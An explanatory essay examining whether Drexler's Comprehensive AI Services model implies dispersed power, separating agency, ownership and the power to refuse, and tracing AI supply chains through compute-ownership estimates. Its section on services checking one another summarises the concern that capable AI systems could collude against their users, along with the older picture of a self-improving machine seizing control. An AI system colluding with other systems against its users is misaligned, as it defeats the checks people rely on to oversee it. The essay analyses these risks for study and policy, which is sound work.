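# Whether Building AI as Many Separate Services Disperses Power

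## What the services model says about who holds power

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how advanced artificial intelligence might develop. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. The model describes a collection of separate AI systems, each of which does a particular job for somebody, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. One of those jobs is building more systems, so the collection can keep growing until it covers more or less anything people want done. Earlier writers on superintelligence had mostly imagined a single machine with general abilities and goals of its own.

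One company can run ten thousand services, so dividing an AI system into services doesn't determine who owns or controls them. Some readers have inferred from the services model that if advanced AI arrives as many services, many different people or organizations will hold power over it. The inference is natural and may turn out to be right, but it doesn't follow from the division into services alone.

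### Services, training and modules

Drexler defines a service as any task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. One system is often both server and client. An aircraft-design service, for example, might call on a flow simulator and a cost estimator, which in turn call on narrower services. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk given the year before the report, Drexler (2018) added limits that are central to the model, saying that AI systems "perform tasks in bounded time with bounded resources". His recurring example is translation, where the job ends once the system has produced the translated text. A translator may need to know a great deal about chemistry or sport to do the job well, but it can have that knowledge without having any project of its own. However, the bounds apply to each task and do not limit how many customers a service has or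 how many services one firm operates.

A modern AI service relies on a model, which a developer first trains and then runs. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a large amount of data until the model does the task well. Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference. Drexler stresses that AI development can separate learning from performing, whereas people do both with the same brain, often at the same time. A developer can freeze a trained model, test it and install a million copies, none of which needs to learn anything further.

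Training a model also takes far more computing than using it once. By his figures for the translation systems of the time, training one took about 10²¹ arithmetic operations and translating a sentence took about 10¹¹, so a provider would have to translate about ten billion sentences to use as much computing as training did. A large fixed cost followed by a tiny cost per use is the classic source of economies of scale, in which the cost per unit falls as one producer's output grows.

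A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once, at high cost, and then adapts to many tasks. Drexler's report predates the term but describes a similar system, a Google network that translated in both directions between twelve pairs of languages. Customers could easily have mistaken it for twelve separate services. The network had 278 million parameters, no more than Google had used for a single pair, and its performance came reasonably close to that of the best single-pair systems.

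An interface is the agreed way for one part of a system to request something from another, including what is sent and what is returned. Engineers call a system modular when its functions are split among parts that interact only through interfaces, so that someone can rework or replace the inside of one part without changing the rest. A wall socket is an interface, and many firms can make kettles that fit it even where a single company supplies the electricity.

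### From a market of modules to general capability

In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller asked what would happen if software modules had different owners and charged each other for their work. They called such a system agoric, after the Greek word for marketplace. The owner of a machine charges programs for storage and processor time. The programs pass the cost on to whoever called them, perhaps with a royalty for their authors, and the final user pays the total. Prices summarize what a service costs, much as an interface summarizes what it does, so a program can compare offers without information about how each supplier works internally.

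Miller and Drexler took much of their economics from Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people act on knowledge no central planner could collect. But they expected prices to coordinate only part of a software economy. Ronald Coase had asked in 1937 why firms exist if prices coordinate production so well. Part of the answer is that haggling, advertising and invoicing cost money, which a firm saves by giving instructions instead. Miller and Drexler thought software would behave the same way, with small programs bundling together into "firms" and leaving "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". They expected competition to produce islands of an efficient size, but did not say how large that would be.

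This earlier vision assumes dispersed ownership. In it, many authors earn royalties, and users who pay by use can leave a supplier without writing off an expensive licence. As know-how spreads, competition pushes the price of a knowledge-based service down towards the cost of the computing. But *Markets and Computation* also suggests, in a passage on software theft, that owners could stop users copying valuable programs by keeping them on a few secure machines, "in a vault if need be", and selling access over a network. The alternative was a sealed, tamper-proof box on or near the user's desk. Companies that sell access to closed AI models today do roughly the first of these.

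By 2019 the argument relied less on the market and mainly on the composition of services. Drexler defines general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities without any fixed limit. In a practical AI system, a capability is a potential service, so general intelligence amounts to an open-ended supply of new services. This definition doesn't require one system to contain them all.

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile covering part of that space. A request goes to the nearest suitable tile. Deep-learning systems already perform this kind of search, and the retailer Alibaba used one to recommend products across billions of items and customers. When a request falls in a gap between tiles, it goes to a service that builds a new service to fill the gap, which is slower and costs more the first time. AI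 research also consists of tasks, so services can take over more and more of it, and the technology can improve at an accelerating pace without any single system rewriting itself.

Drexler relies on the division of labour to explain why the parts should stay separate. A chemical company employs chemists and accountants, and would gain little from having one person do both jobs. Critics who expect a unified system to outperform a set of services reject this step. His most striking evidence for it is another Google translation network, in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks, whose specialities emerged during training without anyone assigning them. This is decent evidence that specialisation is useful, but all the experts were parts of a single model that belonged to one company.

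### Why readers expect power to spread

No single firm makes everything, because specialists do most things better, so by analogy a world of specialised AI services ought to have many suppliers. Drexler gives this some support in Section 33, where he argues that AI capability will not sit in one "box", because the systems outside any particular box will always be more capable in total than the one inside. He also thought the necessary hardware was cheap. A machine that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second cost about $150,000 in 2017, and he judged that it probably matched or exceeded the human brain in raw computing capacity. The same machine could have trained one of the translation systems he discusses in about twelve days. A reader in 2019 could reasonably picture thousands of organisations training and running their own AI systems.

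Even so, the same section contains a warning that access to large-scale machine resources would be critical to anyone hoping to compete in AI development. And the claim about boxes is about systems rather than their owners, so a thousand systems outside the box may have the same owner as the one inside.

Drexler's model has a second attraction for readers worried about power, because it has no single self-improving machine that could pull ahead of everybody and take control, as in the older picture. People could still take control, and Drexler says so. He writes in his preface that his approach makes the question of what AI systems might choose to do look relatively tractable, and draws attention to what humans might choose to do with them. He argues that a bounded service has no use for what philosophers call "convergent instrumental goals", which are aims, such as acquiring resources, that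 help with almost any other aim. But he finds it natural that the human organizations employing such services would pursue these goals eagerly. He also lists the empowerment of bad actors among the model's risks.

Then there are the checks that services can place on one another. Several systems propose answers, others criticise them, and rival teams attack and defend a design. The standard objection is that very capable systems would collude against their users. In Section 20 Drexler replies with a list of conditions that make collusion hard:

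- many participants;
- a plot that fails if even one of them defects;
- different histories and opposed objectives;
- one-off decisions that the others mostly cannot observe;
- little shared knowledge of the situation.

Developers can arrange all five conditions, and often would anyway, because varied proposals and independent critics give better answers. The argument has some force about collusion among machines, but much less about power among people. None of the conditions concerns who owns the systems, and the scheme assumes that somebody can restrict what each component sees. Whoever does so is not subject to the checks. A company or a ministry could build exactly the arrangement Drexler recommends and have a set of services that it could trust to carry out its wishes.

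### What Drexler wrote about centralisation

He answered the question in the title of a short section, "R&D automation is compatible with both strong and weak centralization". R&D automation is his term for AI systems taking over AI research and development.

Drexler begins Section 34 with his view that independent groups at companies and universities were doing the leading research. Automation could leave that arrangement in place, but he expected it to increase the advantages of proprietary tools, integrated systems and large corporate resources. If private, rapidly improving tools made progress much faster, wide gaps could open between competitors, which would in effect centralise the strongest capabilities in a leader. Elsewhere in the report he notes that such a gap between first and second place could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

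Organisational centralisation, the integration of tools and the structure of tasks are, he writes, "distinct considerations, and only loosely coupled", meaning that a change in one forces little change in the others. For example, a single corporation could divide its AI into thousands of narrow services and keep every one of them. A hundred independent firms could each sell an undivided, general-purpose agent built from a model that anyone can download. Separate firms could also offer separate services while all depending on one vendor's development tools. This is as much a problem for critics of the services model as for its enthusiasts, because a proof that unified agents outperform collections of services would not show that few people will control those agents.

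Drexler leaves open whether it is better to disperse capabilities or concentrate them. Policymakers might prefer to keep strong capabilities in one place, where they are easier to control, or to divide complementary capabilities among institutions so that each depends on the others and can see what they are doing.

Section 16, which is about learning, gives more reason to expect concentrated power. Its main example is the self-driving car. A fleet of N cars that sends its experience to one development centre gathers experience N times as fast as a car that learns only from its own journeys. With 100,000 cars, about Tesla's yearly output of vehicles with self-driving hardware at the time, an hour of driving by the whole fleet yields more than eleven years of experience. The centre trains and tests the software, then sends the upgrade to every car. If training costs C, each car's share is C/N.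 For example, a $10 million bill would come to $100 a car across that fleet and $10,000 a car for a rival with a thousand vehicles.

Each car also needs less human supervision, because a person has to explain a puzzling junction only once for the whole fleet. If the developer promptly corrects the cause of each new error, a given car in a fleet of N has at most a one in N chance of being the one to suffer it. Drexler concludes that centralised learning from pooled experience will probably dominate the development of advanced AI agents, and that vehicles learning individually could not compete.

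This technical argument doesn't show that one company must own the pool. Rival carmakers could share data, or a public body could do the training. Beyond some size, a larger fleet also saves little more per car. But a newcomer starts with few cars, little data and high costs per car, and has to compete with an incumbent whose costs are already much lower. This part of the services model is one of the better arguments for expecting concentration.

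Drexler's 2019 claim was about agency. He argued that tasks and decisions can be divided among many AI systems, none of which needs broad goals of its own, and that the whole can still be as capable as a general agent. He allowed that ownership or command of those systems could be either centralised or dispersed. Section 34 names several pressures towards centralisation, but in support of dispersal it says only that research was then spread among many groups and could stay that way. An argument that AI services would disperse control therefore needs additional premises from elsewhere.

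### Abundance and the motive to dominate

Drexler makes a separate argument about power, which he calls Paretotopian, after the economist's term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. He gave it in the 2018 talk and in a later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Suppose two parties each own half of all resources and value them logarithmically, so every doubling is worth the same. If the total grows by half and one party takes 90 per cent of the new total, the other ends up much poorer than before. If the total grows a thousandfold, the party left with 10 per cent still has 200 times what it started with. The party with 90 per cent has 1,800 times what it started with, compared with 1,000 times under an even split. In natural logarithms, that is a gain of 7.5 instead of 6.9, a difference too small to justify risking a war.

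The extra 0.6 is the same gain that a move from 50 to 90 per cent would bring without growth, and it looks small only next to the 6.9. Drexler more or less accepts this in a footnote, where he bases the case on how the choice looks from the starting position. More important here, he grants in the same essay that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". That kind of power is relative, so growth does not create more of it. In the talk, Drexler imagined a future in which poverty is abolished but the ranking of wealth stays the same, with billionaires building starships while the poorest have only orbital spacecraft.

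Drexler's latest synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, draws together twenty-seven essays and repeats his view that intelligence is a resource, "not an entity". In his scheme, competing models propose plans, humans choose among them with AI advice, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks under defined authority and budgets, and other systems monitor the results. He doesn't say which humans choose. His answer to unequal resources is security. He argues that someone with vast resources is a threat only if they use them against others, so the remedy is defensive systems and ways of verifying that nobody is preparing to strike. That may work between states, but it seems a weaker answer to a supplier that raises its prices or cuts off a customer, since neither is an attack.

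Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Drexler thanks in the 2019 report, has read him with admiration for more than a decade. His *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists important questions on which Drexler says little. One is what to make of the trend towards models so large that only a few players can compete, and how much economic concentration to expect at various points in the future. A footnote adds that Drexler touches on several of the listed questions at times, but they are not his central focus. The trend has also changed who can compete. In 2017, a laboratory with one $150,000 machine could train a respectable translation system, but it would not get far with a frontier model now.

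## Deciding what would count as dispersed power

People who expect AI to be "distributed" may mean that many systems will do the work, that many people will own the systems, or that many people will be able to say no to whoever runs them. Drexler's 2019 claim was only that many systems can do the work. Any of the three could happen without the others, and each requires different evidence. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly argues that ownership, bargaining power and access change the value of an otherwise identical technical system.

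### Agency, ownership and the power to refuse

Dispersed agency means that tasks and decisions are divided among many separate AI systems. An assessor asks how many systems make the important decisions, and whether any one of them could carry out a plan alone. Answering these questions takes engineering records rather than a list of shareholders, because the engineering records show which component calls which, what information each receives and what it has permission to do.

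Dispersed ownership means that many independent parties own the systems and the inputs behind them, and receive the income. An assessor can check this using share registers, licences and revenue-sharing contracts, provided they count all subsidiaries of one parent as one owner and note which shares carry a vote. Ownership of companies is already concentrated. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite Gini coefficients for the United States, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything, of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies.

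The power to refuse is dispersed when many parties can decline, withdraw or switch without ruinous loss, so that no single party can dictate terms. To judge this, the assessor asks what each party could do if the other side suddenly made its terms much worse, how long that would take and how much the party would lose. Relevant evidence includes termination clauses, trial migrations, the spare capacity of rival suppliers, past cut-offs and government orders.

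Four invented cases show how one of these can be present without another. Suppose a company sells hospitals a thousand narrow AI services, such as one that reads scans and another that schedules operations. Each service has its own budget, and none can access the whole hospital's records. Agency here is about as dispersed as it could be, but the company can still double all thousand prices in an afternoon.

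Now suppose that a single model does all of that work and twenty million people hold equal shares in it through their pensions. Ownership is very wide, but agency is still concentrated because the managers set the terms. If a hospital's nurses hold shares, that gives the hospital no say over those terms.

In another country, three families own three companies that sell interchangeable models. Customers keep their data and instructions in a common format and can switch companies within a day. Ownership is concentrated, but a company that doubled its prices would lose most of its customers by the next evening. This protection would fail if the three companies raised prices together, because customers would have nowhere to go. It would also fail if everyone left one company on the same day and the other two didn't have enough idle machines to take them in. An assessor should therefore ask whether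 all the customers could leave, because the ability of any one customer to leave is much weaker evidence of dispersed power.

Finally, imagine five thousand clinics that each own an AI service and keep the profits, but run it under a revocable licence from the developer of the same underlying model. A count of firms would show five thousand owners, yet the developer could shut down every service by revoking the licences. Strictly speaking, ownership is not fully dispersed either, because one party owns the most important input. But counts of firms seldom include who owns the inputs, so we should ask separately whether one party can refuse the others access.

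### Exit, voice and the doorkeeper

When a firm or organisation serves people badly, they can leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, vote or organise, which he called voice. He generally treated exit as easier than voice, since voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. He also noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality may leave first, and the rest then have nobody to lead their complaints.

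A business that has rebuilt itself around AI may also find it expensive to leave its supplier. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes what economists call a hold-up problem. A firm reduces its workforce and reorganises its operations around a supplier's models. The supplier then raises its prices and takes much of what the firm had gained, because the firm's only alternative is an inferior model that would leave it behind its competitors. So a customer that could easily have refused the supplier's terms when it signed may have little power to refuse them two years later.

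It's less obvious why any of this should matter when the supplier behaves well. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) addresses the general question by comparing his view of freedom with two older ones. Thomas Hobbes thought people unfree only when something blocks the option they prefer. On that view a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison, an objection Pettit takes from Isaiah Berlin. Berlin required every option to be open, whichever one the person wants. Pettit adds that nobody else may have the power to close an option at will. Someone with a kindly master, or with an employer who may dismiss staff for any reason, may go years without interference and still be able to act only because another person allows it, which Pettit calls domination.

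A hospital's AI supplier might keep prices low for ten years and answer every complaint. On Berlin's account, the hospital would be free because its options would all remain open. On Pettit's account, it would still depend on the supplier's goodwill, and its managers might already be avoiding decisions that the supplier would dislike. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies Pettit's idea to social media and targeted advertising, arguing that their algorithms can change how people behave without interfering with them directly. Hamilton adds that users have little "antipower", Pettit's term for power over those who have power over them. If this is right, a supplier's clean record is poor evidence that power is dispersed, and the assessor has to find out what the supplier could do.

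Pettit lists three ways of interfering with a choice, and an AI supplier can use all of them. It can remove an option by cutting a customer off, attach a penalty to it, such as a higher price, or misrepresent it by quietly providing a worse service under the same name. Carvalho thinks customers would find the last of these hard to detect or prove.

Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, so a supplier does not fail this standard merely by having some discretion, as all suppliers do. The degree depends partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be for the stronger party to interfere, and partly on whether its advantage is temporary, like a mugger's, or rests on something lasting, such as a law that favours employers. A company that happens to have the best model this quarter has an advantage closer to the mugger's. Exit and voice also matter, because customers who can leave, or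 who can organise and sue, make interference more difficult or dangerous.

None of this requires equal wealth. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test", under which people count as free if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Rich and poor could both pass, though he expects this would take a good deal of redistribution. Other philosophers would define domination differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records disagreement about which kinds most need explaining. Whichever theory is best, it is still useful to look for a doorkeeper when judging suppliers.

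### Owners who do not control

The twenty million pension holders resemble the investors that Berle and Means (1932) described in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. In the nineteenth century, the owners of a typical business ran it or appointed those who did. The large corporation then put the wealth of countless people under one central control. Berle and Means compared the investor to an independent worker who enters a factory and gives up control over his own labour. An investor who had been an independent owner might now be "merely recipient of the wages of capital".

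Wide ownership contributes to this loss of control. A person with one twenty-millionth of a company has to do all the work of studying its affairs but gets only one twenty-millionth of any improvement. *On the Rise of Shareholder Primacy, Signs of Its Fall* calls such shareholders "rationally apathetic" and notes that those who do vote usually approve whatever the company recommends. According to Dissent's *The Corporation in America*, their only real power is to sell, and managers' fear of this restrains them very imperfectly. A sale takes no money out of the company, since the share passes to another owner.

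### Whether a share of the income is a share of the power

Proposals for sharing the gains from AI mostly concern income. Under universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash regularly, while under universal basic capital it gives everyone assets, such as shares in AI companies, and people live on the dividends. Growiec and colleagues show that a tax on capital, paid out equally, can produce the same distribution of income as universal basic capital while leaving ownership as concentrated as before.

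In a hypothetical group of 100 people, one person owns all the capital and earns $5 million a year from it. If the state taxes that income at 80 per cent and divides the proceeds equally among all 100, the owner ends up with $1.04 million and everyone else receives $40,000. Incomes are the same if the state instead moves 80 per cent of the shares into equal personal holdings for all 100. The owner keeps every vote under the tax but only 20.8 per cent of them under the transfer, provided the new shares carry votes. If they don't, the owner keeps every vote under the transfer too.

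Growiec and colleagues suspect that the tax would also be less secure, since owners could evade it, move capital abroad or lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits. They call this speculation, but owners would clearly have an incentive to do these things. Their version of universal basic capital forbids people to sell or accumulate holdings, because ownership would otherwise soon become concentrated again. That seems a sensible way to protect income, but it removes the right to sell, which was the one power the passive shareholder of 1932 had. If the shares also carried no votes, citizens would receive an income from them, as from a pension, but have no power over the companies.

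Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that pays them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do essentially all human work. Philanthropy gives citizens the least control. Basic income gives a little more, since citizens can vote for the politicians who tax and regulate the companies. A sovereign wealth fund, which holds shares for the public, also lets the state vote as a shareholder, and basic capital can give that vote to citizens directly. Citizens would have the most control under an idea that Trammell and Ho admit may sound cartoonish, in which each citizen owns some physical equipment and has a switch to turn it off. They include it to show what tangible control over capital would mean at its limit. They compare switching off a machine to going on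 strike, an option that people who live on other people's machines lack because they have nothing to withhold.

The political worry is that people would then have an income only as long as somebody else wished to pay it. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that states and companies have invested in ordinary people largely because they needed people's work and taxes, or feared losing power. They compare a future AI economy with states that live on oil, using an example from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 a head in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut deaths among young children from 159 per thousand births to 9, while Equatorial Guinea cut them only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain generous welfare in such states mainly by rulers'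 fear of revolt. If they are right, resource income made welfare possible, but whether people received it depended on their ability to threaten the ruler. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would still work against a state with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour it does not value highly. Taxpayers also fund the legal system that makes other taxpayers pay, so these transfers don't depend on kindness alone. Norway has put its oil money into a fund worth more than $300,000 per person. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that even if AI systems come to control much of the economy, people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate.

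These are good examples, but they come from countries that still need most of their citizens to work, and whose taxpayers expect to be old one day. Oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, by Drago and Laine's figures, and Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before anyone found the oil. It shows that a strong democracy can share a windfall for decades, but it's weaker evidence about a state that no longer needs its people's labour.

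Sharing income does give people some leverage if they can turn it into something else. Trammell and Ho point out that recipients of a basic income could buy voting shares or productive property, such as a family farm. They could also pay a rival supplier, if there is one. Wide ownership works better when somebody pools the votes, and a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than millions of separate holdings. The sceptics have a stronger case where shares carry no vote, nobody organises the holders, and whoever makes the payments could stop them without losing much.

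Cheap access should also be judged carefully, because a service can be cheap to buy without being cheap to run, and its provider can withdraw even a free subscription. Carvalho argues that if small organisations and individuals could run highly capable AI on their own computers, the leading companies could no longer threaten to cut them off. Carvalho thought this more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but warned that advanced uses might still need a great deal of computing and that governments might restrict them. Even very cheap AI would not settle the argument about basic income. A person with a capable model at home could ignore an AI supplier's threats and still have no way to make the state keep paying that income, so leverage over governments needs separate evidence.

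### Three tests

For any AI service or market, an assessor can ask the following questions in any order, and should expect the answers to differ.

| Test | Question | Evidence that answers it | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed agency | How many separate systems take the decisions that matter, and could one of them carry out a plan alone? | Maps of which component calls which; permissions; decision logs | The number of products or brands |
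| Dispersed ownership | How many independent parties own the systems and their inputs, and who receives the income? | Share registers traced to the final owner; voting rights; licences; revenue-sharing contracts | The number of registered companies, or of people who receive payments |
| Dispersed power to refuse | If one party made its terms much worse tomorrow, could the others all decline, leave or force a change without ruinous loss? | Time and cost of switching; spare capacity at rivals; termination clauses; usable votes and legal remedies | Low prices, or a supplier's record of good behaviour |

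## Tracing an AI service back to its suppliers

A customer that wants to know whether it could refuse an AI company's terms also has to find out which suppliers' terms that company has accepted. The company may rent its model from a second firm, which rents its machines from a third. An assessor can trace these dependencies by starting with the product and working down through seven layers.

| Layer | What it supplies | What to ask about alternatives |
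|---|---|---|
| Application | The product the customer uses | Can the customer take its records and settings elsewhere? |
| Orchestration | Software that receives a request, chooses which services handle it and combines their results | Can it call a rival's services? |
| Model | The trained system that produces the answers | Does another model do the job well enough, and how long would testing it take? |
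| Cloud | Rented computing | Do rivals have spare machines that can run this model? |
| Data centre and power | Buildings, cooling and a grid connection | Is there another site with power, and when would it be ready? |
| Chips | The processors | Does the software run on another design? |
| Chip manufacture | Processor fabrication, memory and packaging | Could another factory make this design at all? |

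At each layer, the assessor records the supplier, its owner, the contract terms, the alternatives and how long a switch would take. Switching time matters because a rival factory that opens in three years is no help against a price rise next month. Where a layer has several suppliers, the assessor traces each one's own suppliers, since companies that look independent can depend on the same source. For example, a clinic might use a note-taking service that runs on Anthropic's Claude and keep a spare that runs on Google's Gemini. The clinic then has two model suppliers, but both models may be running on chips that Google designed.

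### One chain of suppliers

Suppose the clinic's main service comes from a small company that pays Anthropic to use Claude. Anthropic rents computing power from several firms. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, reconstructed one large part of this supply in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

That part consists of more than a gigawatt of computers built around Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Anthropic leases the computers for five years from AI XPV Platform, a company set up to own them. To buy them, AI XPV is borrowing up to $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages. Broadcom, which works with Google on the chips, backs $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the computers.

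The buildings come through a separate chain of suppliers. Anthropic leases space at five sites from Fluidstack, which rents that space from the project companies building the sites. TeraWulf is the developer of one site, Lake Mariner, where Fluidstack's lease runs for an initial ten years. If Fluidstack failed to pay its rent, Google could pay it and take over the lease. In return for promising to back the lease, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

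The clinic's map now has about nine names on it, but they are not all independent of one another. Google designs the chips, guarantees the rent, rents other machines to Anthropic, has invested in Anthropic and sells a competing model. The guarantee gives Google little power over Anthropic as long as everyone pays, because it takes effect only after a default. Replacing a site would be slow, though, because a new one would need permits and a large power connection.

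### Who owns the machines and who uses them

Hyperscalers are companies that own very large data centres, and most rent out computing power. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

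These ownership figures stop at the end of 2025 and are quickly going out of date. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, chips sold during 2026 probably make up more than half of all existing AI computing power by the end of that year.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five large American developers in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

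| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The five developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at about 16 million if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. On these estimates, the five developers used between 38 and 51 per cent of the total in operation, and OpenAI used between 11 and 15 per cent. Much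 of the rest probably goes to recommending posts and advertisements, to smaller developers, and to models for images, video or biology.

The leading labs' share may not stay that low. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20 per cent of the world total between them and their share grew by a third each year, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. Other developers would then have much less to rent, even if the number of cloud companies stayed the same.

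Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, so China's share is probably nearer 8 per cent. Neither share includes machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

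### How good the estimates are

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many of each chip it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from Nvidia's revenue from AI computing. It uses remarks in Nvidia's earnings reports to divide that revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. Small errors in price can noticeably change the result. For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the method gives revenue of about $126 billion, which would mean 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the number at 4 million. For the newer Blackwell chips, Epoch AI's estimate was about 15 per cent below the 3 million that Huang disclosed.

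The next step is to assign the chips to owners, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* counts a cloud company as the owner even when a lab uses the machines, and may list one company as the owner of a data centre that outside investors partly own. It puts a significant minority of chips in an "Other" category. The H100-equivalent is also a rough unit because it reflects a chip's peak arithmetic speed but not its memory.

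After Amazon disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it had deployed, Epoch AI cut its count from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. The cut removed computing power equivalent to roughly 0.7 million H100s, or between 3 and 4 per cent of the world total, nearly all of it Amazon's. Another error of this size could move the hyperscalers' 71 per cent share by a few points. Ownership would still look concentrated, but I would rely less on the eight-point rise since early 2024.

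The estimates of how much computing each company uses vary more in quality. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases the OpenAI estimate on 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI disclosed, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives almost the same result. The Anthropic estimate rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The largest uncertainty for Meta is how its computing is split between its AI lab and advertising, and the documentation calls its assumption about this "vibe-sy".

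### Chips and chip factories

Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the world total. Labs can also use other companies' chips. Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably accounted for about half of Anthropic's capacity by power, and Google's TPUs for part of the rest, while OpenAI relied mostly on Nvidia.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes both Nvidia's leading chips and Google's TPUs, for which Broadcom places the manufacturing orders. A lab that moved from Nvidia to Google would therefore still depend on the same manufacturer. Both kinds of chip also need high-bandwidth memory, which accounts for 63 per cent of AI chip component costs, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

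Huawei's supply chain is more separate, but it is small. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. Huawei is therefore hardly an alternative to Nvidia for a large customer that needs machines next year.

### Links between separate companies

A list of company names leaves out investments, loans and long-term contracts, several of which appear in Anthropic's filings for its public share sale in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 per cent and that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Neither company can simply give Anthropic orders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that a special class of shares will let the founders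 largely run the company indefinitely. But funding that depends on targets still gives the funder influence that a share register would not show.

Anthropic has contracted to spend at least $276 billion with three cloud companies: $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the clouds deliver. Its own customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), so Anthropic could lose its income much faster than it could get out of these contracts.

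In a compute-for-equity deal, a cloud company gives a lab computing, or money to spend on it, in exchange for shares. Other deals exchange computing for a claim on the lab's revenue. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes how OpenAI got Microsoft's computing cheaply and in return promised Microsoft billions of dollars of cloud purchases and a share of OpenAI's revenue (20 per cent in 2025). Money invested this way can return to the cloud company as sales.

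OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. It has agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). The two companies depend on each other. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of Microsoft's filings which found that about 70 per cent of its AI revenue came from OpenAI. Cutting OpenAI off would therefore hurt Microsoft badly, which gives OpenAI some power to refuse Microsoft's demands.

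Large companies can also absorb a start-up without buying it. In 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of the AI start-up Inflection, to run its consumer AI division. Meta hired the chief executive of Scale AI, a data company, as part of a deal that cost it about $15 billion. The start-up can then remain on the register as a separate firm after the people who made it a possible rival have left. Competition authorities may review these deals and partnerships, but the assessor should record them whether or not anyone has found them unlawful.

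### Common mistakes

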